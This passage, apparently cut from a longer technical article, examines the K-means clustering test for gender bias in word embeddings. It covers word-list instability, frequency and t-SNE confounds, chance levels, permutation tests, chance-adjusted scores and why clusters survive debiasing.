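P(x | A) is the probability of finding the word x near the female words, and P(x | B) is the probability of finding it near the male words. The measure based on these probabilities did not clearly depend on word frequency, and labels based on it would also be less circular. But it is noisy for rare words and requires the training text, which users of a ready-made embedding often don't have.

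### Evidence from other bias measures

Wang and colleagues' results for three list lengths are direct evidence about the clustering score. Most research on unstable word lists concerns other measures, and much of it deals with seed words, which researchers use to represent a concept such as "female" when measuring bias.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers, seven of which had reused seeds from earlier work. To see how much the seeds mattered, they trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and two genres of book reviews, with 20 resampled versions of each corpus. In one comparison, they measured how close different sets of female seeds were to unpleasant words. The sets gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography, so a scholar comparing the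 genres could reach different conclusions with different seeds. One of the "female" sets consisted of stereotyped words such as *nanny* and *socialite*.

They also tested whether the pairing of the seeds mattered. With the usual pairs, such as *man* and *woman*, one axis accounted for most of the variation in the *New York Times* embedding. When they shuffled the pairs, so that *man* might go with *daughter*, no single axis dominated. Shuffling had the opposite effect for words about social class. With artificial seed sets from Wikipedia, the main axis tended to account for less of the variation the more similar the two sets were in meaning (a correlation of −0.67).

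*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with newly written code and reproduced most of the results. The link between similarity and variation reappeared for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but was almost absent or slightly reversed for the book reviews. Both teams used WEAT and principal component analysis, and neither ran the clustering test.

In *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021) tested how bias scores change when words are missing from a list. They started with a small random part of a word list, recomputed the score each time they added words, and repeated this 100 times. A list is robust if the results stay close together. On a scale where 1 means no variation, robustness ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the list, the embedding and the measure. Very short lists were the least stable, but lists with 6,484 sentiment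 words were often not much more robust than a list of 290 occupations. The study did not test clustering accuracy; its three measures were WEAT, a test based on the ranking of similarities and another based on a sentiment classifier.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on three corpora, each with 32 random seeds, and scored words with projection, a variant of projection, and Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour-counting measure. Most words got similar scores whatever the random seed, and unstable scores were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 frequent words. These are the most reassuring results for bias labels, since the clustering test usually draws on frequent words. But the three measures often disagreed, and Du and colleagues didn't test clustering accuracy either.

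Du and colleagues also found acceptable consistency across 23 gender pairs (not the same 23 as Hall Maudslay and colleagues used). This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of a whole set and rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of about 0.09 between them is enough to reach 0.7, the usual threshold. Individual pairs can therefore disagree a lot while their average is fairly stable, which is a good reason to use many pairs instead of one.

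### Resampling the lists

None of these studies can tell a researcher how much a particular clustering score depends on its word list. The researcher can find out by repeating the test with different lists:

1. Draw gender pairs at random from a larger pool, with replacement, and compute a gender direction from them in the original embedding.
2. Rank the remaining words along this direction and take the top 1,000 on each side.
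3. Draw 500 words from each side without replacement. Drawing a word twice would give it double weight in K-means.
4. Run K-means on these words in every embedding under comparison, with several random starts, and compute each score.
5. Repeat about 100 times, then report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores.

The clustering has to be redone for every draw, because a different set of words can move the cluster centres. Varying the pairs and the words separately can help show which matters more. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found that their results hardly changed after 80 runs and that 40 might be enough, although clustering accuracy may need more.

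Two draws of 500 words from the same 1,000 share half their words on average, so the range will understate how much a completely different list could change the score. The range also doesn't reflect the effect of choosing which words to exclude. To measure that, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure without words about sport, bodies and clothing.

The difference between two debiasing methods' scores on the same draw is useful for comparing them. If one method scores lower in 95 of 100 draws, its advantage doesn't depend much on which words are drawn, even if the two methods' ranges of scores overlap. If it scores lower in only 60, the order of the two methods could easily be reversed on a single published list.

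## What K-means picks up in a set of word vectors

K-means may not divide the words by gender, even with a carefully chosen word list. It finds the two groups with the least spread inside them, which could be male-leaning and female-leaning words, common and rare words, or words about sport and words about fashion.

### The objective and the flat boundary

K-means tries to make the squared distances between the words and their cluster centres as small as possible in total:

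W = Σ ‖x − μ₁‖² over all x in cluster 1 + Σ ‖x − μ₂‖² over all x in cluster 2

Here x is a word's vector, and the centres μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the vectors in each cluster. The words' total squared distance from their overall average doesn't depend on the clusters, and it equals W + B, where

B = (n₁n₂ / n) ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words in the clusters. Minimising W is therefore the same as maximising B. A split does well if the two centres are far apart and neither cluster is very small. With 1,000 words, the factor n₁n₂/n is 250 for an even split and only 90 for a split into 900 and 100.

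A word belongs to cluster 1 if it is closer to μ₁ than to μ₂, that is, if ‖x − μ₁‖² < ‖x − μ₂‖². When we multiply this out, ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(x − m) · (μ₁ − μ₂) > 0, where m = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

The boundary between the two clusters is flat and crosses the line joining their centres at its midpoint, at right angles. In effect, K-means assigns each word to a cluster using only its position along that line.

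The test can only find groups that a flat surface separates at least roughly. If the male-leaning words formed a ring around the female-leaning ones, K-means would cut through both groups and score about 50%, even though the groups didn't overlap.

### The link with principal components

The line between the two centres usually lies close to the first principal component, the axis along which the words vary most. Ding and He explained why in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (2004). We can assign each word in cluster 1 the number √(n₂/(n·n₁)) and each word in cluster 2 the number −√(n₁/(n·n₂)). The squares of these numbers add up to 1. If we multiply each word's vector by its number and add the results, the squared length of the sum equals B.

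K-means thus searches for the list of numbers that makes B largest, where the list may contain only two different values. Without that restriction, the best list would be the words' rescaled positions along the first principal component. K-means therefore tends to split the words along their axis of greatest spread, whatever that axis represents.

No split into two clusters can remove more variance than the first principal component accounts for. But the best split doesn't have to follow that component, because splitting the words along an axis where they form two clumps removes more variance than splitting them along an axis with the same spread but only one clump.

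### An example with two axes

Suppose the words differ along only two axes. On the gender axis, half the words follow a bell curve centred at +1 and the other half follow one centred at −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the second axis, which is unrelated to gender, all the words follow a single bell curve with standard deviation s.

For K-means, the better of two splits is the one that removes more variance. Cutting the gender axis at zero puts the averages of the two halves at about +1.01 and −1.01, slightly beyond ±1 because the few words on the wrong side of zero count towards the other cluster. This split removes 1.01², or about 1.02, units of variance per word. Cutting the second axis instead puts the averages at ±√(2/π) · s, or about ±0.80s, and removes 0.64s².

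| s | Removed by splitting on gender | Removed by splitting on the second axis | Clustering accuracy | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 98% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 98% | 98% |
| 1.3 | 1.02 | 1.08 | about 50% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.43 | about 50% | 98% |

The linear classifier also uses a flat boundary, but it learns where to put that boundary from labelled words, so it can ignore the second axis. It misclassifies only the words that lie on the wrong side of zero, about 2% of them.

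Every row has the same amount of gender information, but the clustering accuracy falls from 98% to about 50% when s passes 1.26, the value at which the two splits remove the same amount. A debiasing method that left the gender axis unchanged and slightly stretched the other one could therefore look completely successful.

The first principal component switches from the gender axis to the second axis earlier, at s = 1.12, because the gender axis has a total variance of 1.25. When s is between 1.12 and 1.26, the second axis has more variance, but the best split is still by gender because the words form two clumps on the gender axis.

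The starting centres also matter here. Even at s = 1.5, the split by gender is a local minimum, so a single run whose first two centres differ mainly in gender can end there, and it would score 98%. With enough starts, the score would drop to about 50%, the correct result for this test.

The usual list of extreme words strongly favours a split by gender. A similar calculation shows that K-means would split the 1,000 extreme random vectors described earlier along an unrelated axis only if that axis had about three times the spread that the gender direction has in the whole vocabulary. Fixed word lists don't favour a gender split in this way, and debiasing removes most of the effect, so in both cases K-means is more likely to split the words by something other than gender.

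### Flowers and insects

Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, found such a case in real vectors. They clustered the flower and insect names from WEAT in three embeddings trained on Wikipedia, averaging over 20 runs. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary from labelled examples, on words similar in meaning to the flowers and insects, and tested it on the original names.

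| Embedding | K-means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 95.7% | 100% |
| GloVe | 94.1% | 100% |
| CBOW | 62.6% | 93.9% |

K-means put only about 31 of the 50 flower and insect names in the right cluster when it used vectors from CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. Words such as *tulip* and *cockroach* should be easy to tell apart, and the SVM's score shows that the CBOW vectors do distinguish flowers from insects.

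This isn't an exact counterpart of the two-axis example, because the SVM's boundary could curve. Some of the gap may come from that rather than from a wide, unrelated axis. Lauscher and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

One of the paper's own debiasing methods trains a neural network to make the same flower and insect names equally similar to each pleasant or unpleasant word. In the CBOW vectors, this reduced the WEAT effect size from 1.13 to 0.60 and the SVM's accuracy slightly, from 93.9% to 90.8%, but the K-means score rose from 62.6% to 85.7%. The network seems to have changed the shape of the space in a way that made flowers and insects easier for K-means to separate.

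Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, deliberately produced a low clustering accuracy for gender in a GloVe embedding. They computed the first principal component of the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *he* and the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *she*, then removed it from every vector. Clustering accuracy on 1,000 words was then 53%, but an SVM trained on 1,000 words still predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 80% accuracy.

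Du and Joseph conclude that the remaining gender information has a curved structure. That is possible, but their SVM allowed a curved boundary, and they don't report results for a linear classifier. The information could also lie along straight axes with too little spread to determine the K-means split.

A clustering accuracy near 50% means that the best two-way split of these words doesn't follow the labels, or that K-means failed to find the best split. The vectors may still contain information about the labels.

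### Word frequency as the widest axis

Word frequency is a likely competitor to gender as the basis for K-means clusters. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined five English embeddings, including the Google News vectors and GloVe. In all five, the words shared a large common component, with the average vector about a sixth to a half as long as a typical word vector. After they subtracted this average, much of the remaining variation lay in about eight of the 300 dimensions. Words' positions on the top two principal components were visibly related to word frequency.

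They then removed the average vector and the top few components (three for word2vec, two for GloVe) and tested how well the vectors clustered by meaning, for example into animals and places. For word2vec, the share of correctly grouped words rose from 72.0% to 81.7% on one set of concepts and from 75.0% to 84.1% on another. GloVe's scores didn't change on these two sets and rose by about one point on a third. So the top components can lower clustering accuracy, but how much depends on the embedding and the words.

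The training process offers an explanation. Gong, He and colleagues (2018) point out in *FRAGE* that training programs usually start all the vectors near the origin and adjust a word's vector when the word appears in the text. In their measurements, the vectors of frequent words moved about twice as far as those of rare words. Rare words therefore tend to stay near the origin and near each other. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare. In a word2vec embedding, for example, the neighbours of *Peking* included *quickest* and *multicellular* but not *Beijing*.

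The effect is probably weaker in the clustering test. Gong and colleagues counted the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare, and nearly all of the 50,000 entries Gonen and Goldberg started with would probably count as popular. Mu and Viswanath's components also describe the whole vocabulary, and 1,000 words chosen for their gender lean may vary most along a different axis.

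If K-means split the words by frequency, the score would depend on how frequency relates to the labels. Suppose one cluster contains the 500 most common words, and 350 of them lean male. The other cluster then has 350 female-leaning words, and the score is 70%. If the male-leaning and female-leaning words are matched for frequency, the same split gives about 50%, however much gender information the vectors hold. Matching removes one cause of misleadingly high scores, but it doesn't prevent misleadingly low ones.

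Later models also encode frequency. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021), words of similar frequency clustered together, with rare words near the origin and frequent ones further out. English-only BERT had the reverse arrangement. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) found that a word's frequency in the training text distorts its similarity to other words.

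### Centring and length normalisation

Subtracting the same vector from every word (centring) doesn't change the distances between words, so it has no effect on K-means unless the vectors are scaled to length 1 afterwards. For example, two words might be at (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the 3 is a component that all words share. Their cosine is 0.8, so after scaling they are 0.63 apart. Subtracting the shared (3, 0) first moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposite each other and 2 apart.

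Normalising vectors without centring them first makes words with a small individual component all point in nearly the same direction as the shared vector. K-means might group these words together for that reason alone. Researchers who report normalising their vectors should also report whether they centred them first.

Normalisation removes differences in vector length, which depend partly on word frequency, as Gong and colleagues' explanation implies. But some frequency information must remain in the vectors' directions, because Gong and colleagues found the neighbours of rare words by cosine, which ignores length.

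### Clustering a t-SNE drawing

A t-SNE drawing like the one that Hall Maudslay and colleagues clustered can have quite different groups from the original vectors. T-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For words i and j at distance dᵢⱼ,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all words k other than i

where σᵢ adapts to how crowded the region around word i is. A setting called perplexity determines it and corresponds roughly to the number of close neighbours each point should have. The program then arranges points on a plane so that their neighbour probabilities, computed with a slightly different formula, are as similar as possible to these.

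*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) applied t-SNE to data whose structure was known. For 500 random points in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clusters, while a perplexity of 30 spread the points almost evenly. In another test, one group was ten times as dispersed as the other, but both looked about the same size in the drawing. The distances between groups in a drawing could also be meaningless.

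False clusters raise the clustering score only if they happen to match the bias labels. Distorted sizes and distances are a more direct problem, because K-means depends on both. A small group of closely related words can take up a large area in the drawing and pull a cluster centre towards it.

T-SNE can also make groups look much more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, using the fact that adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change the drawing. The constant multiplies the top and bottom of the formula above by the same factor, which cancels. If the squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, adding 100 makes them 101 and 104. All the words are then almost equally far apart, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same drawing. Even a perfectly clustered drawing is therefore no evidence that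 the groups were far apart in the original vectors.

K-means chooses the split that minimizes W, the within-cluster sum of squares. Adding a constant to the squared distance between every pair of words increases W by the same amount for every split into two clusters, so the best split stays the same. Clustering accuracy measures how well the clusters match the labels, and it can be 95% even when the gap between the clusters is small.

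t-SNE can also hide groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space, and the t-SNE plot showed both. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two groups disappeared from the plot. That point would hardly affect K-means on the original vectors.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues support their main finding with an SVM as well as t-SNE. They trained the SVM to recover the words' original gender lean, and the same method again came out best. The SVM still classified 88.9% of the words correctly on the Wikipedia embedding, so much of the gender information remained. It is safer to cluster the full vectors and use t-SNE only for illustration.

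### How to check what K-means has split on

The difference between the cluster centres, μ₁ − μ₂, is the direction K-means has used to separate the words, and the words furthest along it in each direction often show what it means. If they are *striker* and *goalkeeper* at one end and *fabric* and *sleeve* at the other, the clusters mostly reflect topic. A researcher can also compute the cosine of μ₁ − μ₂ with each of the first few principal components. In the two-axis example with s = 1.5, the cosine would be close to 1 or −1 for the second axis and close to 0 for the gender axis.

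It also helps to compare W for the K-means clusters with W for the groups given by the bias labels. If W is larger for the K-means clusters, the algorithm stopped at a poor solution and needs to be run from more starting points. If W is much smaller for the K-means clusters and the accuracy is low, some other difference between the words outweighs the one the labels describe.

A researcher can test whether the clusters reflect word frequency by labeling each word as above or below the list's median frequency and computing the clustering accuracy again with these labels. If the clusters match frequency better than gender, the original score provides little evidence about gender. Clustering only words of similar frequency is a useful second test. The first test also works for part of speech or any other property that a researcher can label.

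Using more than two clusters can reveal information that a two-way split misses. In the example with s = 1.5, four clusters that divide both axes remove about 2.45 units of variance, compared with 1.99 for four slices along the second axis. K-means would therefore separate the words by gender, and giving each cluster its majority label would classify 98% of the words correctly. But this score rises with the number of clusters even if the labels are random, so it needs to be compared with the score for shuffled labels.

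Another clustering method may also help. scikit-learn's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* shows K-means dividing stretched groups in the wrong places and recommends Gaussian mixtures, which can fit clusters of different shapes. A Gaussian mixture would recover the two groups in the example, given enough words. But in 300 dimensions, an unrestricted cluster shape has 45,150 separate values to estimate, far too many for 500 words per cluster. One would have to reduce the dimensions or restrict the shapes first.

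One can also remove a suspected axis from all the vectors and rerun K-means. In the two-axis example, deleting the second axis raises the score from 50% to 98%. In real embeddings the score can also fall, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the second principal component of GloVe before applying Hard Debias. Such a fall is ambiguous, because the removed component may have carried some of the gender information. Training a linear classifier on some of the words and testing it on the rest can help show whether that information remains.

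## Working out the chance level

The researcher always takes the better of the two ways to match clusters to labels, so clustering accuracy can't fall below 50%, and random clusters score above 50% on average. They score slightly above it for 1,000 words and well above it for 16. Some researchers still treat 50% as the score of an unbiased embedding. Wang and colleagues describe a value of 0.5 as "perfectly unbiased", and *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) judges its scores by how close they come to 0.5.

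### A formula for the chance level

Suppose half of n words lean female and half lean male, and a program divides them at random into two clusters of equal size. Before taking the maximum, the share of matches, a, is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

SD(a) = 1 / (2√(n − 1)), or about 0.5/√n

If a is 53%, the score is 53%. If a is 47%, the score is also 53%. The average score is therefore 50% plus the average distance of a from 50%. On a bell curve, the average distance from the middle is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which gives

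chance level ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√n

where the constant is 0.399 before rounding. To halve the excess over 50%, a researcher needs four times as many words.

| Words | Chance level, formula | Chance level, exact | Standard deviation of a | Lowest score that fewer than 5% of random splits reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60.0% | 59.5% | 12.9 points | 87.5% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 55.8% | 7.1 points | 68% |
| 200 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 3.5 points | 58% |
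| 1,000 | 51.3% | 51.3% | 1.6 points | 53.2% |
| 2,000 | 50.9% | 50.9% | 1.1 points | 52.3% |

### Counting the splits of 16 words

The WEAT sets of science and art words have eight words each, few enough to count every possible result. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 words for the first cluster. If k of those eight are science words, the other 8 − k are art words, and the number of ways to get this result is

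C(8, k) × C(8, 8 − k) = C(8, k)²

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of eight. Dividing by 12,870 gives the probability. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

| Science words in the first cluster | Number of splits | Share of all splits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,900 | 38.1% | 50% |
| 3 or 5 | 6,272 | 48.7% | 62.5% |
| 2 or 6 | 1,568 | 12.2% | 75% |
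| 1 or 7 | 128 | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0.02% | 100% |

About 62% of random splits score 62.5% or more, and about 13% score 75% or more. Only 38% get the supposedly unbiased score of 50%.

With so few words, the test also often misses better-than-chance clustering. If each word had a 70% chance of landing in the right cluster, accuracy on the 16 words would reach 87.5% only about one time in ten.

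### GBDD and the science and art words

Lauscher and colleagues used these 16 words to test Generalized Bias-Direction Debiasing (GBDD), a relative of Hard Debias that doesn't need matched pairs such as *she* and *he*. GBDD takes two sets of words, subtracts each word vector in one set from each word vector in the other, and finds the main direction b of the differences. It then subtracts each vector's component along b, as Hard Debias does with the gender direction, but it does this for every word and doesn't rescale the result. For the science and art test, b is the direction that separates science from art. To keep training and testing apart, Lauscher and colleagues computed b from words similar in meaning to the 16 and clustered only the 16. They did the same with 25 flower and 25 insect names.

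| Embedding | Science and art, before | Science and art, after GBDD | Flowers and insects, after GBDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 100% | 62.9% | 56.0% |
| CBOW | 90.6% | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| GloVe | 100% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| Chance level | 59.5% | 59.5% | 55.8% |

The last row comes from the calculation above. Lauscher and colleagues don't give a chance level, but their conclusion that GBDD completely confuses K-means is consistent with these scores. The 62.9% score is only 3.4 points above chance, though it might suggest some remaining separation to a reader who expected chance to be 50%. A single random split of 16 words typically lands about nine points from the average. Each score is a mean over 20 runs, which reduces the noise by an unknown amount because runs on the same vectors often end in the same clusters.

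This reading assumes that the scores use the better matching, which gives the larger of a and 1 − a. The paper doesn't mention this step, but its results imply it. Two of the undebiased embeddings averaged 100% over 20 runs, but about half of those runs would have scored 0% if K-means' arbitrary cluster numbers had been used unchanged. Also, no K-means average in the paper is below 52.4%.

An SVM has no matching step, so its chance level for these words is 50%. After GBDD it scored between 50.0% and 50.6%, which agrees with the K-means result. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because the SVM also scored 50% on a German translation of the words before any debiasing, when K-means scored 98.3%.

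Lauscher and colleagues' two other methods, used alone, left the science and art scores at 95% or higher, far above any plausible chance level.

The same group later put the clustering test on a public platform, where users can run it on their own embeddings and word lists. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) describes a significance test for WEAT but gives no chance level for clustering. A user who gets 60% accuracy on the science and art words could easily mistake that score for evidence of bias.

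### Double-Hard Debias against chance

Wang and colleagues used much longer lists, so chance explains less of their scores. They don't compare the scores with a chance level either. The table shows in brackets how many standard deviations each score is above 50%, calculated with the formula for SD(a).

| Embedding | 200 words | 1,000 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe after Hard Debias | 59.0% (2.5) | 62.1% (7.6) | 68.1% (16.2) |
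| GloVe after Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% (0.4) | 55.5% (3.5) | 59.5% (8.5) |
| word2vec after Hard Debias | 79.5% (8.3) | 74.3% (15.4) | 79.8% (26.6) |
| word2vec after Double-Hard Debias | 71.0% (5.9) | 52.3% (1.5) | 56.7% (6.0) |

On the shortest list, Double-Hard Debias brings the clustering accuracy for GloVe down to 51.5%, slightly below the chance level of 52.8%. If the words were independent of each other, random clusters would almost never produce the other two scores, even though those scores look low.

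Oddly, the word2vec score is close to chance only on the 1,000-word list. Wang and colleagues tuned the method at this list length by keeping the lowest of several scores, which also lowers the chance level. The lowest of ten independent random scores on 1,000 words would average about 50.2%, compared with 51.3% for a single random score. The 52.3% on this list may therefore partly reflect the tuning, as the scores of 71.0% and 56.7% on the other lists suggest.

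### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the chance level without a formula:

1. Run K-means and record the clustering accuracy.
2. Keep the clusters as they are, and hand the same labels out again at random among the words.
3. Compute the accuracy with the shuffled labels, again taking the better matching.
4. Repeat this many times, say 10,000. The average is the chance level.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, usually with 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator so that it can't be zero. K-means never uses the labels, so it doesn't need to be rerun for each shuffle.

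Shuffling the labels is more useful for averages than for a single run with two clusters, where it only approximates the exact probabilities given by the hypergeometric distribution. To test a mean over 20 runs, a researcher can keep all 20 clusterings and, in each round, shuffle the labels once, score every clustering against them and average the 20 scores. If the runs mostly end in the same clusters, the shuffled averages will vary about as much as single scores do, and the p-value will reflect that.

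The test has a serious weakness when the list contains related words. *Midfielder*, *midfielders* and *defender* are likely to have the same label and land in the same cluster, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated words. Shuffling assigns each word's label separately, as if the words were independent, so the chance scores vary too little.

In an extreme case, a list of 1,000 words might consist of 100 families of ten, with all the words in a family sharing a label and a cluster. The list would then behave like a list of 100 words. The chance level would be 54.0% instead of 51.3%, and the standard deviation of a would be 5.0 points instead of 1.6. A score of 55.5%, like the one for GloVe after Double-Hard Debias, would be only 1.1 standard deviations above 50%.

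Smaller families would also matter, because having m words in each family divides the number of standard deviations by √m. With families of four, the 55.5% would fall below the usual threshold of about two standard deviations. The 59.5% on 2,000 words would fall below it only with families of about 19. Nobody has measured the effective size of the families in these lists, so the lower score is much less certain than "3.5 standard deviations" suggests.

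One remedy is to shuffle labels between whole families of related words, so that every word in a family gets the same label. This requires a way to define the families. Grouping the inflected forms of a word is easy but misses pairs such as *midfielder* and *defender*. Grouping words by their vectors catches such pairs, but groups that are too broad will also capture the gender pattern that the test is meant to detect.

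### Clusters of unequal size

K-means often produces clusters of different sizes, which changes both the chance level and the highest possible score. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ words, with half the words carrying each label,

chance level ≈ 0.5 + 0.8 √(n₁n₂) / (n√n)

highest possible score = 0.5 + (size of the smaller cluster) / n

If 1,000 words split into clusters of 900 and 100 instead of two equal clusters, the chance level falls from 51.3% to 50.8%, and the highest possible score is 60%. A score of 60% then means that every word in the small cluster has the same label, whereas with equal clusters it means that 400 words are in the wrong cluster. Researchers should therefore report the cluster sizes along with the score.

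In a short list, one unusual word can determine the score. If K-means puts one of 16 words in a cluster by itself, the score is 56.25%, whichever word it is. Depending on the cluster sizes, the chance level for 16 words ranges from 55.8% to 60.7%. The chance level of 59.5% used above for Lauscher and colleagues' science and art scores assumes equal clusters. They don't report cluster sizes, so this figure could be off by a few points.

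### Scores that correct for chance

Some measures build the correction into the score. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give the general form:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 on average for random clusters and negative for agreement below chance.

The best-known example is the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index is the share of word pairs for which the labels and the clusters agree on whether the two words belong together. It can be misleadingly high for random groupings. In an example in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011), two groupings whose overlaps were picked at random have a Rand index of 0.677 but an adjusted Rand index of −0.014.

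For the 16 words, a clustering accuracy of 62.5% corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of −0.004, and 50% corresponds to −0.07. Both are what one would expect from chance. For long lists with equal clusters and equal numbers of each label, the index is approximately

adjusted Rand index ≈ (2 × accuracy − 1)²

An accuracy of 92.5% thus becomes 0.72, and 74.3% becomes 0.24. GloVe's accuracy of 59.5% after Double-Hard Debias becomes 0.04, although that accuracy is 8.5 standard deviations above 50%. The index measures the strength of agreement, and even weak agreement can be statistically significant when the list is long, so a researcher needs to report a p-value as well.

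The expected score depends on how the random clusterings are generated. The usual adjusted Rand index keeps the cluster sizes fixed and shuffles the words between clusters. Gates and Ahn object that K-means fixes only the number of clusters, and show that the choice of random model can change which clusterings look most similar. The effect is small in the two-cluster test, where the chance level for 1,000 words with balanced labels is between 50.1% and 51.3% whatever the cluster sizes. Keeping the sizes fixed also suits the question here, which is whether the clusters K-means found match the labels.

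A score with a minimum of 0 isn't necessarily adjusted for chance. In *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, Gagolewski (2022) rescales accuracy so that its minimum is 0 for any number of clusters. With two clusters and balanced labels, the formula is 2 × accuracy − 1, so random equal splits of 16 words average 0.19. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that an index that can't go below 0 can't average 0 for random groupings. V-measure also has a minimum of 0, and it averages 0.05 for random equal splits of 16 words but less than 0.001 for 1,000 words.

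### Baselines in recent studies

Researchers who study language models have begun to report such baselines. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in models made by finetuning each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of instruction data. They asked whether models with similar biases shared a pretrained model or a set of instruction data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is higher when the members of a group are close to each other and far from the other group.

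| Grouping | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Random (average of five) | 0.014 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 |
| K-means (median of 30 runs) | 0.104 |

Grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, twice as high as random grouping, but the difference was not significant when Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100 times. The score for grouping by pretrained model was significant. Without the baselines, a reader could have taken 0.028 for a weak effect of the instruction data.

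However, their test has the same weakness with families. They trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed, so the three copies are closely related. If each set of copies counted as one family, the four families could be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and shuffling whole families could not give a p-value below one third. The better evidence is that they found the same pattern in a separate group of models built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

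Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a score. They asked language models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. They then pooled the predicted questions with the actual points of disagreement, clustered those with the same meaning and counted the clusters that contained both kinds. A cluster with one question can never contain both, so the count depends heavily on cluster sizes. To calculate a baseline that accounted for this, they kept the clusters fixed and shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

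For basketball games, 13.4% of clusters contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The Metaculus predictions fell further below their shuffled baseline, by 31 points compared with 26, although the raw scores make them look about three times as good.

### Better than random, or better than other words

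Shuffling the labels shows whether the clusters match the labels better than random clusters would, but not whether words chosen for their gender lean are easier to separate than comparable words chosen without regard to gender.

A small p-value from the permutation test rules out an accidental match between the clusters and the gender labels, but it doesn't show that gender is unusually prominent in the embedding, because the usual labels come from the embedding itself. A researcher could rank the vocabulary from *rural* to *urban* and take the 500 words at each end. K-means might separate these two groups as well as it separates the gender list, and the test would again give a tiny p-value, because shuffling destroys the link between labels and vectors that the selection created. To test whether gender is unusually prominent, the researcher would need to choose other lists in the same way,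 along directions unrelated to gender, then debias and cluster them as before.

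## Reading a score taken after debiasing

Comparing gender with other directions matters most after debiasing. Because of how the test picks its words, removing almost any direction would leave clusters. The 92.5% clustering accuracy that Gonen and Goldberg found after Hard Debias is therefore not, by itself, evidence that gender is unusually hard to remove from the embedding.

### Why clusters survive the removal of one direction

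Words picked for their extreme positions along the gender direction g also differ in other ways, so clustering can still separate most of them after debiasing removes g. Similarly, if we picked the 500 tallest and the 500 shortest adults in a city, the two groups would also differ in weight and shoe size, so we could still tell most of them apart after deleting everyone's height from the records.

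The covariance matrix S records how much each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. Multiplying S by g gives a vector, Sg, whose entries are the covariances between each coordinate and the words' projections on g. If the vectors roughly follow a bell curve in every direction, the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning vector differ by a multiple of Sg. Deleting g removes only the part of this difference that lies along g, and leaves a multiple of

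Sg − (g · Sg) g

This is zero only if Sg points along g, meaning g is one of the embedding's principal axes. In the earlier example with random vectors, every direction was a principal axis, so deleting the chosen one left no difference between the groups. Real embeddings vary much more along some axes than others, and there is no reason for the gender direction to be a principal axis.

Suppose each word has only two coordinates, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Let g be the first axis. Then Sg is (1, 0.6), and deleting g leaves (0, 0.6). If we take the top 500 of 26,189 words on each side, the two groups average +2.44 and −2.44 on the first axis, and therefore +1.46 and −1.46 on the second. Within each group, the standard deviation on the second axis is about 0.83. After the first coordinate is deleted, K-means can only split the words along the second axis.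 It splits them at about zero, which puts 96% of them on the side that matches their label.

| Correlation between the axes | Clustering accuracy after deleting g |
|---|---|
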